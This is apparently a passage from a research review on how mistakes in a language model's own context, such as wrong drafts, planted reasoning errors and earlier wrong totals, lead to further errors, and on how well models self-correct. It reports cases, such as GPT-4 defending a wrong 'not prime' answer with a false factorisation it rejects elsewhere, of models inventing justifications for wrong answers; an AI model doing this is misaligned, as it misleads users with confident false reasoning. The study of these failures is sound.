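The model's choice in the prize-or-frog game deserves no weight as evidence, but a line of working usually deserves some. When a model writes 72 − 15 = 57 in the café sum, it has done a calculation that depends on the question. Writing down the result helps because a network has a limited number of layers for each token, and it can use the written 57 in its next calculation. If it gave its own text no weight, it would have to start again at every step. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing by writing the result down, because the question already fixes the answer.

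The theory can accommodate this by replacing p(a | θ), rather than deleting it, with the probability that the model itself would write a if θ were true. In the game that probability is 0.5 wherever the prize is, so it cancels and the answer is the same as for an intervention. If the model gets such subtractions right 90% of the time, it should give its answer of 57 a 90% probability of being correct, even if the textbook authors it learned from were right 99.9% of the time. It should give a guess such as "Maxwell" only the probability the guess had when the model sampled it. This is hard to apply because a wild guess can look identical to a careful calculation on the page.

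An experiment on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, shows how much the written reasoning contributes to the model's choice of action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it immediately choose one of four moves. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above chance. By the last quarter, the average was 0.92.

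Two details don't fit the simple idea that an early guess reinforces itself. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, about halfway through the trace. When the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled beforehand, typically by some 500 tokens, so the announcement can't have caused it. Earlier reasoning could have. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the opening of a trace from a different decision, the model's forced choice tended to follow the transplanted text. But the prompt showed the whole grid, and in Ortega and colleagues' theory, a model given all the relevant information has no hidden knowledge to infer from its own actions. Reliance on the written working, which is normally useful, therefore explains the transplant result better than self-delusion does.

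Kumaran and colleagues' results pose a different problem for the theory. If Gemma 3 failed to distinguish its own words from other people's, a visible answer should have influenced it equally no matter who the prompt said had written it. Yet the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. Self-delusion can explain why a model counts its own guess as evidence, but not why it gives that guess more weight than someone else's.

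### After reinforcement learning

Ortega and colleagues considered models trained to predict other people's text. Reinforcement learning instead trains a reasoning model on its own traces, and a model that builds on a wild guess as if an expert had supplied it will tend to lose reward. The theory therefore predicts that this training should reduce self-delusion, much as retraining did in the padlock game. It should also bring the model's reliance on its own text closer to how reliable that text is, which may mean more reliance on a routine subtraction and less on a half-remembered name.

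The correction is likely to be incomplete. A reward for the final answer teaches a model little about steps that are nearly always right. If 99% of its subtractions are correct, trusting all of them rarely lowers its reward, so the few wrong ones will go uncorrected. A model that learns to trust its steps on those problems may trust them too much on harder ones. Training with checkable answers also teaches it little about opinions or forecasts, for which a rule-based grader usually has no answer key. The positive slopes in the martingale test came from such subjects, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the models tested. This is consistent with an incomplete correction, although writing conventions could also explain the slopes.

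A better test would show one model its own guesses, before and after reinforcement learning, and measure how much its confidence rises each time. If the theory is right, the rise should shrink most after training on the kinds of questions whose answers could be checked during training. Douglas and colleagues ran their experiments only on very small networks and list full-scale language models as the next step.

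## How earlier mistakes in the context cause later ones

Researchers have also measured how mistakes in a model's earlier text affect its next statements. In an early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 often defended a wrong answer with a false claim that it rejected when asked about the claim separately. For example, it wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and in a new session GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

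### Justifying a wrong yes or no

Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? (All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator both represent a given state and attend a given college? (The answer was always no.)
- Can a traveller get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights? (The answer was always no.)

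ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before showing any working. Testing a large number for primality takes more steps than a network can do in one forward pass, so the first word was partly a guess. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. Every wrong answer came with a justification. When a model wrongly answers "no" about a prime, no true factorisation exists to support that answer, so the model has to invent one or withdraw the answer.

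When the researchers asked each model about its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So the models mostly had the knowledge to avoid these claims. The rates may be slightly too high, because the correct answer was usually "no" (as in "Is 10733 divisible by 3?"), and any bias towards "no" would raise them.

Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers. They made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates were at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. Snowballing still occurred in about 95% of the answers that GPT-4 got wrong. In one reply, ChatGPT miscounted the flights out of a city as three instead of two, then listed a third that did not exist. Reasoning models now write their working before they answer, so starting with an unsupported "yes" or "no" is less of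 a problem, but a miscount in the working can still cause later errors.

### Errors in a running total

A false factorisation supports the answer before it, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that mistakes can also lead to further mistakes that don't support an earlier answer. Their task was long but very easy. The prompt listed 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If the total was 57 and the next word was "alarm", with the number 88, the correct reply was 145.

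With thinking off, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got nearly every first turn right. Yet by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To see whether the error rate was rising, the team scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that it stays constant.

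The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, choosing what share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. For example, a model might score 98% on the first turn, 90% at turn 100 after a history with no errors, and 70% after a history in which half the totals are wrong. Length would then account for 8 points of the drop and the errors for another 20. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of the errors self-conditioning.

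Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models were less affected by length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they also got worse as errors increased. The paper reports that self-conditioning grows with model size, though a model that starts near 100% can also lose more accuracy.

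Sinha and colleagues link the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model that predicts likely text may continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Suppose it has learned that 90% of bookkeepers get 1% of entries wrong and the other 10% get 30% wrong. After ten faultless entries, the probability it should give to a mistake in the next one is about 1%. After ten entries with two mistakes, the writer is probably one of the careless bookkeepers, and the probability rises to 26%. A model that generates text according to these probabilities will then make mistakes in sums it can do.

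### Thinking, checking and forgetting

Qwen3 models with thinking on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removed their earlier reasoning traces, which left less to imitate. Their new traces did not refer back to the earlier totals, so the models may have avoided self-conditioning by ignoring those totals, without recognising that they were wrong.

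Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma 3. The model's earlier working, including its mistakes, stayed in the context during that test, so the comparison can't show whether Qwen3 was protected by its training or by the absence of earlier reasoning traces from its context.

Another prompt told the models to check the previous total each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks used up its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in, and its accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. (They had no self-conditioning to cure, so the prompt had little to offer them.)

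Deleting old turns worked better. A sliding window keeps only the most recent turns in the context, and Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. The method suits this task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. It would fail if turn 90 depended on a detail from turn 3. A smaller window also shortens the input, so the gain may not come only from removing errors.

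A similar effect may occur in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% of those in simulated online shopping and 48% of those in household tasks in a text-based world. These judgements are rough and cover only failed runs, and an agent may also repeat an action because it has found no better option.

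### Solving a problem again with a wrong draft in view

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that thinking did not protect models from earlier mistakes in the context. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with or without one or two wrong draft solutions in the prompt. They told the model to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution. The drafts came from the three strongest open models on each test, so a model was often reading another model's work. The team kept only problems that those three models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong.

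One wrong draft typically lowered the open models' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics, and often by more on the other tests. Across all 60 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.1% to 17.7%. GPT-5 fell from 86.0% to 82.8% and Gemini 3 Pro from 95.8% to 94.2%. With so few problems, these two small drops are weak evidence of any effect.

Some reliance on a draft is reasonable, since the models could not know that every draft in this condition was wrong. With a correct draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.7%. If a share q of the drafts is right, its expected accuracy is therefore

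73.7q + 17.7(1 − q)

The formula predicts better accuracy than the unaided 51.1% only when more than about 60% of the drafts are correct, and a model that is right 51.1% of the time can't produce drafts that good. If each answer became the next draft, the formula predicts that accuracy would fall to 46.3%, then 43.6%, and eventually about 40%. The calculation is rough because it treats all problems alike and uses drafts from other models. Still, when Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B in such a loop, its accuracy declined from round to round, while a majority vote over independent answers kept improving.

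### How the draft shapes the new solution

A longer prompt could lower accuracy just by distracting the model. To test whether the draft also shapes the new solution, the team used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. Each solution forms a tree with numbers at the tips and operations at the branching points. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another.

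If the task is to make 24 from 8, 4, 3 and 2, a wrong draft might be (8 + 4) × 3 − 2, which equals 34. Changing two operations gives (8 − 4) × 3 × 2 = 24, so the distance is 2. Another right answer, 8 × (4 + 2 − 3), has a different shape and is further away.

The models' solutions were closer to the draft when it was in the prompt than when it was not, even after the researchers deleted the sentence that allowed the models to reuse sound ideas. A solution can be close to the draft without being wrong, as the example shows, but the closeness means that the draft shapes the solutions as well as distracting the models. Cheng and colleagues call this influence on later reasoning contextual drag.

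### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

In another version, the prompt repeatedly stated that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. The table shows percentage accuracy on 132 GPQA questions and 653 Game of 24 puzzles.

| Model | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, wrong draft | GPQA, draft labelled wrong | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, wrong draft | Game of 24, draft labelled wrong |
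|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 16.9 | 32.1 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 64.9 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.9 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |

The paper concludes that the warning is not enough, and every labelled score here is below the unaided one, but the size of the remaining loss varies widely. On GPQA, the warning recovered nearly 90% of what Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B had lost, but only about a third of GPT-OSS-120B's loss. The harm on GPQA is somewhat larger than the scores show, because the warning rules out one option and should have made the questions easier. On the 60 competition problems, the warning made GPT-OSS-120B's results worse. The model scored 60% unaided, 47% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 33% with a labelled one.

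A model warned about a draft's final answer still has to find the faulty step or discard the draft. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that pretraining teaches models to rely on coherent text in the context, and that attention-based networks have no real way to reset their reasoning. This doesn't explain why Nemotron recovers so much better than GPT-OSS.

Identifying a draft as incorrect did not always improve accuracy either. The team looked separately at the runs in which the model's own output called the draft incorrect. On problems from one 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B scored 34% in those runs, compared with 57% unaided, while Nemotron-7B scored 72%, compared with 63% unaided. This selection favours runs that were going well, which may explain part of Nemotron-7B's gain, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored lower than it did unaided.

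### Cleaning the context and retraining the model

Cleaning the draft before the model used it recovered much of the loss. In the more successful method, the model first planned a solution without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that fitted the plan. On GPQA, this brought Nemotron-32B to 68.5% and Qwen3-32B to 58.4%, slightly above their scores without a draft. On a test of code reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached 62.9%, compared with 75.8% without a draft. Asking the model to correct the draft first was less reliable, which the researchers attribute to the draft's influence on the correction. Both methods at least double the computation, and solving the problem without a draft would often work as well.

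The team also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples. In half of them, the reasoning trace contained a judgment that the draft was incorrect, followed by a solution the model had written without a draft. In the other half, it contained a judgment that a correct draft was right, and the draft's answer was reused. On the 60 competition problems, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from about 18% to 26%, but accuracy with a correct draft fell from 74% to 48%. At these rates, the fine-tuned model is more accurate than the original only if fewer than about a quarter of the drafts are correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised accuracy with wrong drafts by just 2 to 5 points.

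### Justifying, imitating and copying

A wrong line in the café sum could lead to more mistakes in each of these ways. After writing 72 − 15 = 67, a model might defend it with the false claim that 67 + 15 = 72. It might get a later, unrelated multiplication wrong because the working so far looks like a careless person's. Or it might start again with the old working still in its context and set out the sum in the same faulty way.

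Of these examples, only the false proof looks like a model defending a conclusion. A model that makes a new error in the running total isn't defending anything. With contextual drag, the draft often comes from another model, and it keeps some of its influence even when the model is clearly told that the draft is wrong. Zhang and colleagues favour a simpler explanation even for snowballing, which is that training teaches a model to continue a text consistently.

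The differences may also explain why thinking protected Qwen3 in one experiment but not the other. In the running-total experiment, the earlier replies were just numbers, and the model could work out the sum again from the list of words. In the other, Cheng and colleagues told it to go through a complete written solution.

Even a bare wrong answer earlier in the context can lower a model's accuracy. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in a model's earlier turns while the user merely repeated the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy on 43 problems about shapes. Three small open models lost 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and 24% to 62% after five. A model's success rate on a question without the planted answer barely predicted its success rate with it.

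Nam and colleagues also checked which wrong answers seven small models gave on GPQA, where the planted mistake was a wrong option picked at random. About a third of the models' wrong answers would match it by chance. The share was between 45% and 87% after two planted turns, and between 75% and 99% after ten. These models were mostly copying the planted answer, because a general loss of accuracy would have spread the errors over all the wrong options.

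## Errors planted in a model's reasoning

The wrong drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were finished solutions. Other researchers plant a mistake in unfinished working. They change a reasoning trace at a chosen point, delete everything after the change and let the model continue. They then compare its final answers with the ones it reaches from the unchanged trace. In the café sum, the model might continue from its own working with the last line changed to "72 − 15 = 67". If it reached £114 in 95% of runs from the correct line and 60% from the wrong one, the error would have lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points.

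The design goes back to Lanham and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to test whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. According to Garcia's *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), they found that cutting a trace short or corrupting its steps can lower accuracy, so at least some of the text affects the answer. In a study of self-correction, however, a drop in accuracy after planted errors means the model failed to correct some of them. A model that corrected every planted error would appear, on the original test, to ignore its own reasoning.

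### Models that build on the error

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models part of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They altered the partial solutions in five ways and tested each alteration on 100 problems. The first introduced an arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and the second changed units, such as from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. The third kept the correct equation but added a false claim that the problem's author thinks the result is something else. The fourth removed steps, and the fifth added irrelevant remarks. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

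| Change | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18.0 | 58 | 25 | 7 |
| Unit change | 8.6 | 33 | 20 | 8 |
| False claim | 2.8 | 7 | −2 (a gain) | 0 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra remarks | 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Arithmetic errors did the most damage, and the loss depended heavily on model size. Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, the two smallest models, lost 58 and 56 points. Models with about 8 billion parameters lost 25 to 35, and no larger model lost more than 8. The figures for unit errors probably overstate the harm, because some questions don't specify a unit and a correct duration in seconds could be marked wrong. The models used the phrase "the partial solution" in their replies, so they probably treated the working as supplied by the user.

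In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues put the errors in the model's own turn. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced one error, such as changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model continued from the altered text. All seven models also continued the same set of altered openings that Llama had written. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

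| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in Llama's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

On these figures, only R1's self-correction was robust, although Silver and colleagues apply the word to all the self-correction they observed. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which had no special reasoning training, reached the right answer about 40% of the time without being asked to check anything. In one case, Qwen worked out a whole bill with a planted discount of 50%, then corrected the discount to the 30% given in the problem and started again. Silver and colleagues infer that reasoning training strengthens an ability that models already have.

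The models kept more of their accuracy on the harder problems of MATH-500 than on GSM8K. Command R7B, for example, kept 31% of its usual accuracy on MATH-500 and 12% on GSM8K. The difference may have little to do with self-correction, because 100 tokens cover a smaller part of a long solution and the planted change may miss the part that decides the answer.

### The prefix dominance trap

Both experiments used mistakes that the models hadn't made themselves, whereas *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used the openings of the models' own failed attempts. QwQ-32B and several smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output each answered every AIME 2024 question 32 times. For each model, the researchers picked ten questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and kept the first 15% of one wrong answer to each. The model then continued each opening 16 times. Accuracy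 was nearly 20 points lower than when the models answered without an opening, an effect the paper calls the prefix dominance trap.

Some of this gap follows from how the openings were selected. Suppose an opening leads to the right answer with probability s, and s averages p over all the openings a model might write. Failed attempts contain more than their share of bad openings, so the expected accuracy from the opening of a failed attempt is

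p − Var(s)/(1 − p)

Suppose a model writes two openings equally often, and one leads to a correct answer 88% of the time and the other 32%. The model's overall accuracy is 60%, but 85% of its failures start with the worse opening, so its accuracy is about 40% when it continues from the openings of failed attempts.

The gap therefore measures how much the chance of success varies between openings. Such a large variation after only 15% of the text is notable, though its size is uncertain with ten questions per model. It doesn't show that the openings contained errors, since a clumsy method could also lower the chance of success. When the researchers let parallel attempts exchange short summaries, the gap for a 14-billion-parameter model shrank from 19.9 to 7.8 points.

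### Reasoning models that recover

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found much more recovery. They tested nine open reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's own trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, changed it there and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight were right. The seven changes were:

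- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters scattered through the last step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

In most cases the models recovered almost every time, and only the smallest was clearly weaker. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still recovered more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps, each followed by some of the model's own reasoning.

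Recovery depended far more on which model continued the trace than on which model had started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ and 65.3% when it continued its own traces. Some of the small model's failures may be unrelated to the changes, because a weak model can solve a problem once by luck and fail it on most later attempts.

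Newer models are also better at finding errors. On the puzzles that Tyen and colleagues used in 2023, GPT-4 found the first wrong step in 17% to 62% of traces, depending on the puzzle, while OpenAI's o3 found it in 64% to 92%.

After most of the changes, the models soon wrote something like "Wait, hold on". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change. About 15% of sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt. The share rose after every change except the paraphrase, then returned to normal within about five sentences. On the logic problems, when the change was an unrelated opening a tenth of the way through the trace, adding "Wait" straight after it raised recovery by 20.5 points. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised recovery by less than one point, presumably because the models already recovered from most wrong steps.

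### Timing, wording and extra text

Changes made early in the trace did more harm than late ones, possibly because the model had already stated its answer by the later cuts. Kang and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after their first candidate answer.

The paraphrase reduced accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to preserve the content and a check of 100 examples by hand suggested that it did. It removed most of the hesitation from the trace, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote traces 22% to 62% shorter than their originals, while the other two wrote much longer ones.

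Recovery usually takes extra text. Inserting a wrong step lengthened the trace by a median of 16% across the nine models, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 158%. The averages are higher, at 58% and 229%, partly because of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Its traces grew about fivefold even after a correct step from another model, so much of that extra length can't come from handling an error.

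### Why some models recover and others don't

The losses of the smallest models show that size matters, but training matters too. QwQ-32B-Preview recovered from an error in its own opening more often than Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are more than twice as large but had no reasoning training.

The errors also differed in how easy they were to find. Many of the changes in Silver and colleagues' experiment misquoted a number from the question, so a model could catch them by rereading the question, but to reject 9 × 4 = 15 it has to redo the multiplication. The amount of correct reasoning around the error varied too. Von Recum and colleagues usually altered one step and left the earlier reasoning intact, whereas the models in the other experiment had only 100 tokens to continue from, including the error.

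The wording of the planted text may matter as much as its content. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 66.4% after an error in its own opening but only 24.0% after one in Llama's. Silver and colleagues found that the model began its usual self-checking only when the opening resembled its own style. In the paraphrase result, a change of style also reduced checking, even without an error. Both look like activation failures, because the same models check their work when the preceding text sounds more like their own. R1 recovered about equally well from both kinds of opening, so a model need not depend on style this much. Von Recum and colleagues suggest adding examples of recovery to the training data.

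### Answering from the question

A right final answer doesn't prove that the model corrected anything, because it may have disregarded the working and solved the question again. Let g be the share of runs in which the model does this, s its accuracy on the question alone, and c the share of the remaining runs in which it corrects the error. Then

accuracy = gs + (1 − g)c

QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy was 95.2% when it was given only the question and 66.4% when it continued from an opening of its own reasoning that contained an error. It could have reached the lower figure by always using the opening and correcting the error in 66.4% of runs, or by ignoring the opening in about 70% of runs and never correcting the error in the rest.

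Which of these happened matters to any claim that the model detected a mistake. Garcia therefore proposes a control in which the model sees the question without a trace. If the model is about as accurate without the trace as with it, its resistance to planted errors is not evidence of how it uses the trace. Qwen 2.5-3B passed this check on GSM8K, scoring 6% without a trace and 97% with a complete correct one.

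A model may need the trace if it must answer immediately but not if it can reason at length, so the control has to let the model write as much as the main experiment does. Every model in von Recum and colleagues' study had solved the problems from the question alone, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the models corrected the error or started over.

The replies only sometimes show whether a model noticed the planted error. After an invented fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", which suggests it had found the problem. But when Silver and colleagues planted "20 servings" in the reasoning for a question about cartons of 15, Nemo 12B simply divided by 15. It may have rejected the 20, or it may just have taken the 15 from the question.

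### Copying the last stated answer

A planted error can also lower accuracy without affecting the reasoning. Written solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model that reads a complete solution may just repeat that line.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B complete solutions and corrupted one third of each. Corrupting the first or middle third left accuracy at 97% or 98%, but corrupting the last third lowered it to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The loss shrank from 76 points to 4, so most of the original loss came from the answer line and isn't evidence that the important calculation happens near the end.

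He then varied the working and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B answered every question correctly when both were correct. It scored 95% when wrong working was followed by the right answer line, and 40% when correct working was followed by a wrong one. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came last and in 2% when it appeared in a header before the question.

The effect also occurs with text the model wrote itself. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final line in 69% of cases when it had written the working and 63% when it hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect seems to fade in larger models. In one version of the test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen followed the wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 1% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

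Small models rely on their reasoning steps as they write them. When Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B after one step and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 27% after three steps and 56% when it finished. But a model may simply copy the answer if an experimenter supplies a trace that already states one, as some of the partial solutions in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study did. One ended with the correct equation 14 − 12 = 2 and the claim that the problem's author thinks the result is 4. Ministral 3B answered 4, which could reflect deference to the author or plain copying.

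Removing the answer line can cause other problems. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence that included "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral replacement, its accuracy was 27%, down from 61% with the answer line in place. The clearest evidence for the effect therefore comes from changing the answer line rather than deleting it.

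### A right answer after a wrong trace

A reasoning model's visible answer can disagree with its trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began each trace with text from GPT-5 containing an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and compared the trace's conclusion with the visible answer. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output corrected the trace in fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems. But in 55% to 78% of problems, the trace reached a wrong result and the visible answer was still right.

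Qwen3-4B more often corrected the trace itself, in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH-500 problems. It gave a right answer after a wrong trace in another 20.1% of GSM8K problems and 10.8% of MATH-500 problems.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and propose that the models detect the error without writing about it. A simpler explanation is that the model may redo the sum in the short solution it includes in its visible answer. The researchers tested this by hiding the question and, separately, by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted in both tests. It also persisted on newly written problems, which counts against memorisation. However, neither test rules out recalculation, because the trace can repeat the numbers from the hidden question, and an opening phrase doesn't stop a model from redoing the sum.

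In Garcia's results, which appear to conflict with these, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same R1-trained family followed a wrong answer line 98% of the time. Room to recalculate would also explain this difference, because his models seem to have answered almost immediately.

The R1-trained models rarely recovered this way from their own errors. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its traces and gave the right answer after only about one in nine of those traces. One likely reason is that a model's own errors cluster on problems that are hard for it.

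To look for a mechanism, Phan and colleagues recorded internal activations as the models wrote right answers, both after wrong traces and after correct ones. They call the average difference between the two sets of activations a critique vector. Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also made the models better at finding errors in other people's solutions, raising scores on one test by about 5 points.

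The vector may represent a general tendency to object more than an ability to find mistakes. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly", and adding it sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct work. On unaltered problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, adding it raised no model's score by more than two problems out of 30 in either year. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on those problems come from missing knowledge, which closer checking can't supply.

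## The same error as the model's own and as someone else's

Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message to test whether models fail to correct errors that they know enough to correct. In the paper's example, a question about 1 + 1 is followed by the line "The answer is 3". The model ended its turn without adding anything when the line was in its own turn, but replied that the answer is 2 when the line was in the user's message.

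*Self-Correction Bench* turns the comparison into one number:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer. If accuracy is 28% when the error is in the model's own turn and 80% when it is in the user's message, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, or 65%. A value of zero means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

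### Results on planted errors

The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first consists of 286 questions that a small child could answer, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. The second has 1,313 problems from GSM8K, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into the worked solution. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems from PRM800K, with mistakes that language models made while solving them. Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode switched off. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, the error is in the model's own turn and is followed by one extra word.

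| Set | Model's turn | User's message | Model's turn + "Wait" | Model's turn + "But" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 | 92.2 |
| GSM8K | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 61.1 |
| PRM800K | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 | 43.0 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the very easy questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Four models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on two of the puzzles that Tyen and colleagues used, so the effect isn't confined to mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that accepted prefills, corrected 99.7% of the very easy errors in the user's message but only 42.7% in its own turn.

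Letting the model write more did not remove the gap. When Tsui raised the output limit on PRM800K from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.8% with errors in the user's message, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% with errors in its own turn.

Because the blind spot is a ratio, models with similar blind spots can have very different accuracies. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K, with an accuracy of 2.0% when the error was its own and 18.1% when it was the user's, so it usually failed in either case. Qwen2.5-7B had a blind spot of 79% on GSM8K, but its accuracy was 19.0% when the error was its own and 89.5% when it was the user's, so most outcomes depended on whose error it was.

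Tsui's design can't separate the effect of the role label from the effect of starting a new turn. The new turn may matter most on the very easy questions. "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, so a model can stop after it, whereas a model is expected to respond to a user's message.

### The models' natural errors

All of these figures come from planted errors. Tsui also tested mistakes that three small models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had made and left uncorrected in two published collections of mathematical and factual answers. He gave each mistake back to the model that had made it, in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes, depending on the model and the collection. When he left out the two hardest sources of problems in one collection, the range for that collection rose to 10.5% to 12.5%.

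When the errors were in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted GSM8K errors but only 6.4% of its own errors from one of the collections. This is probably because natural mistakes fall mostly on problems that are hard for the model, and it often can't recognise them whichever message they appear in.

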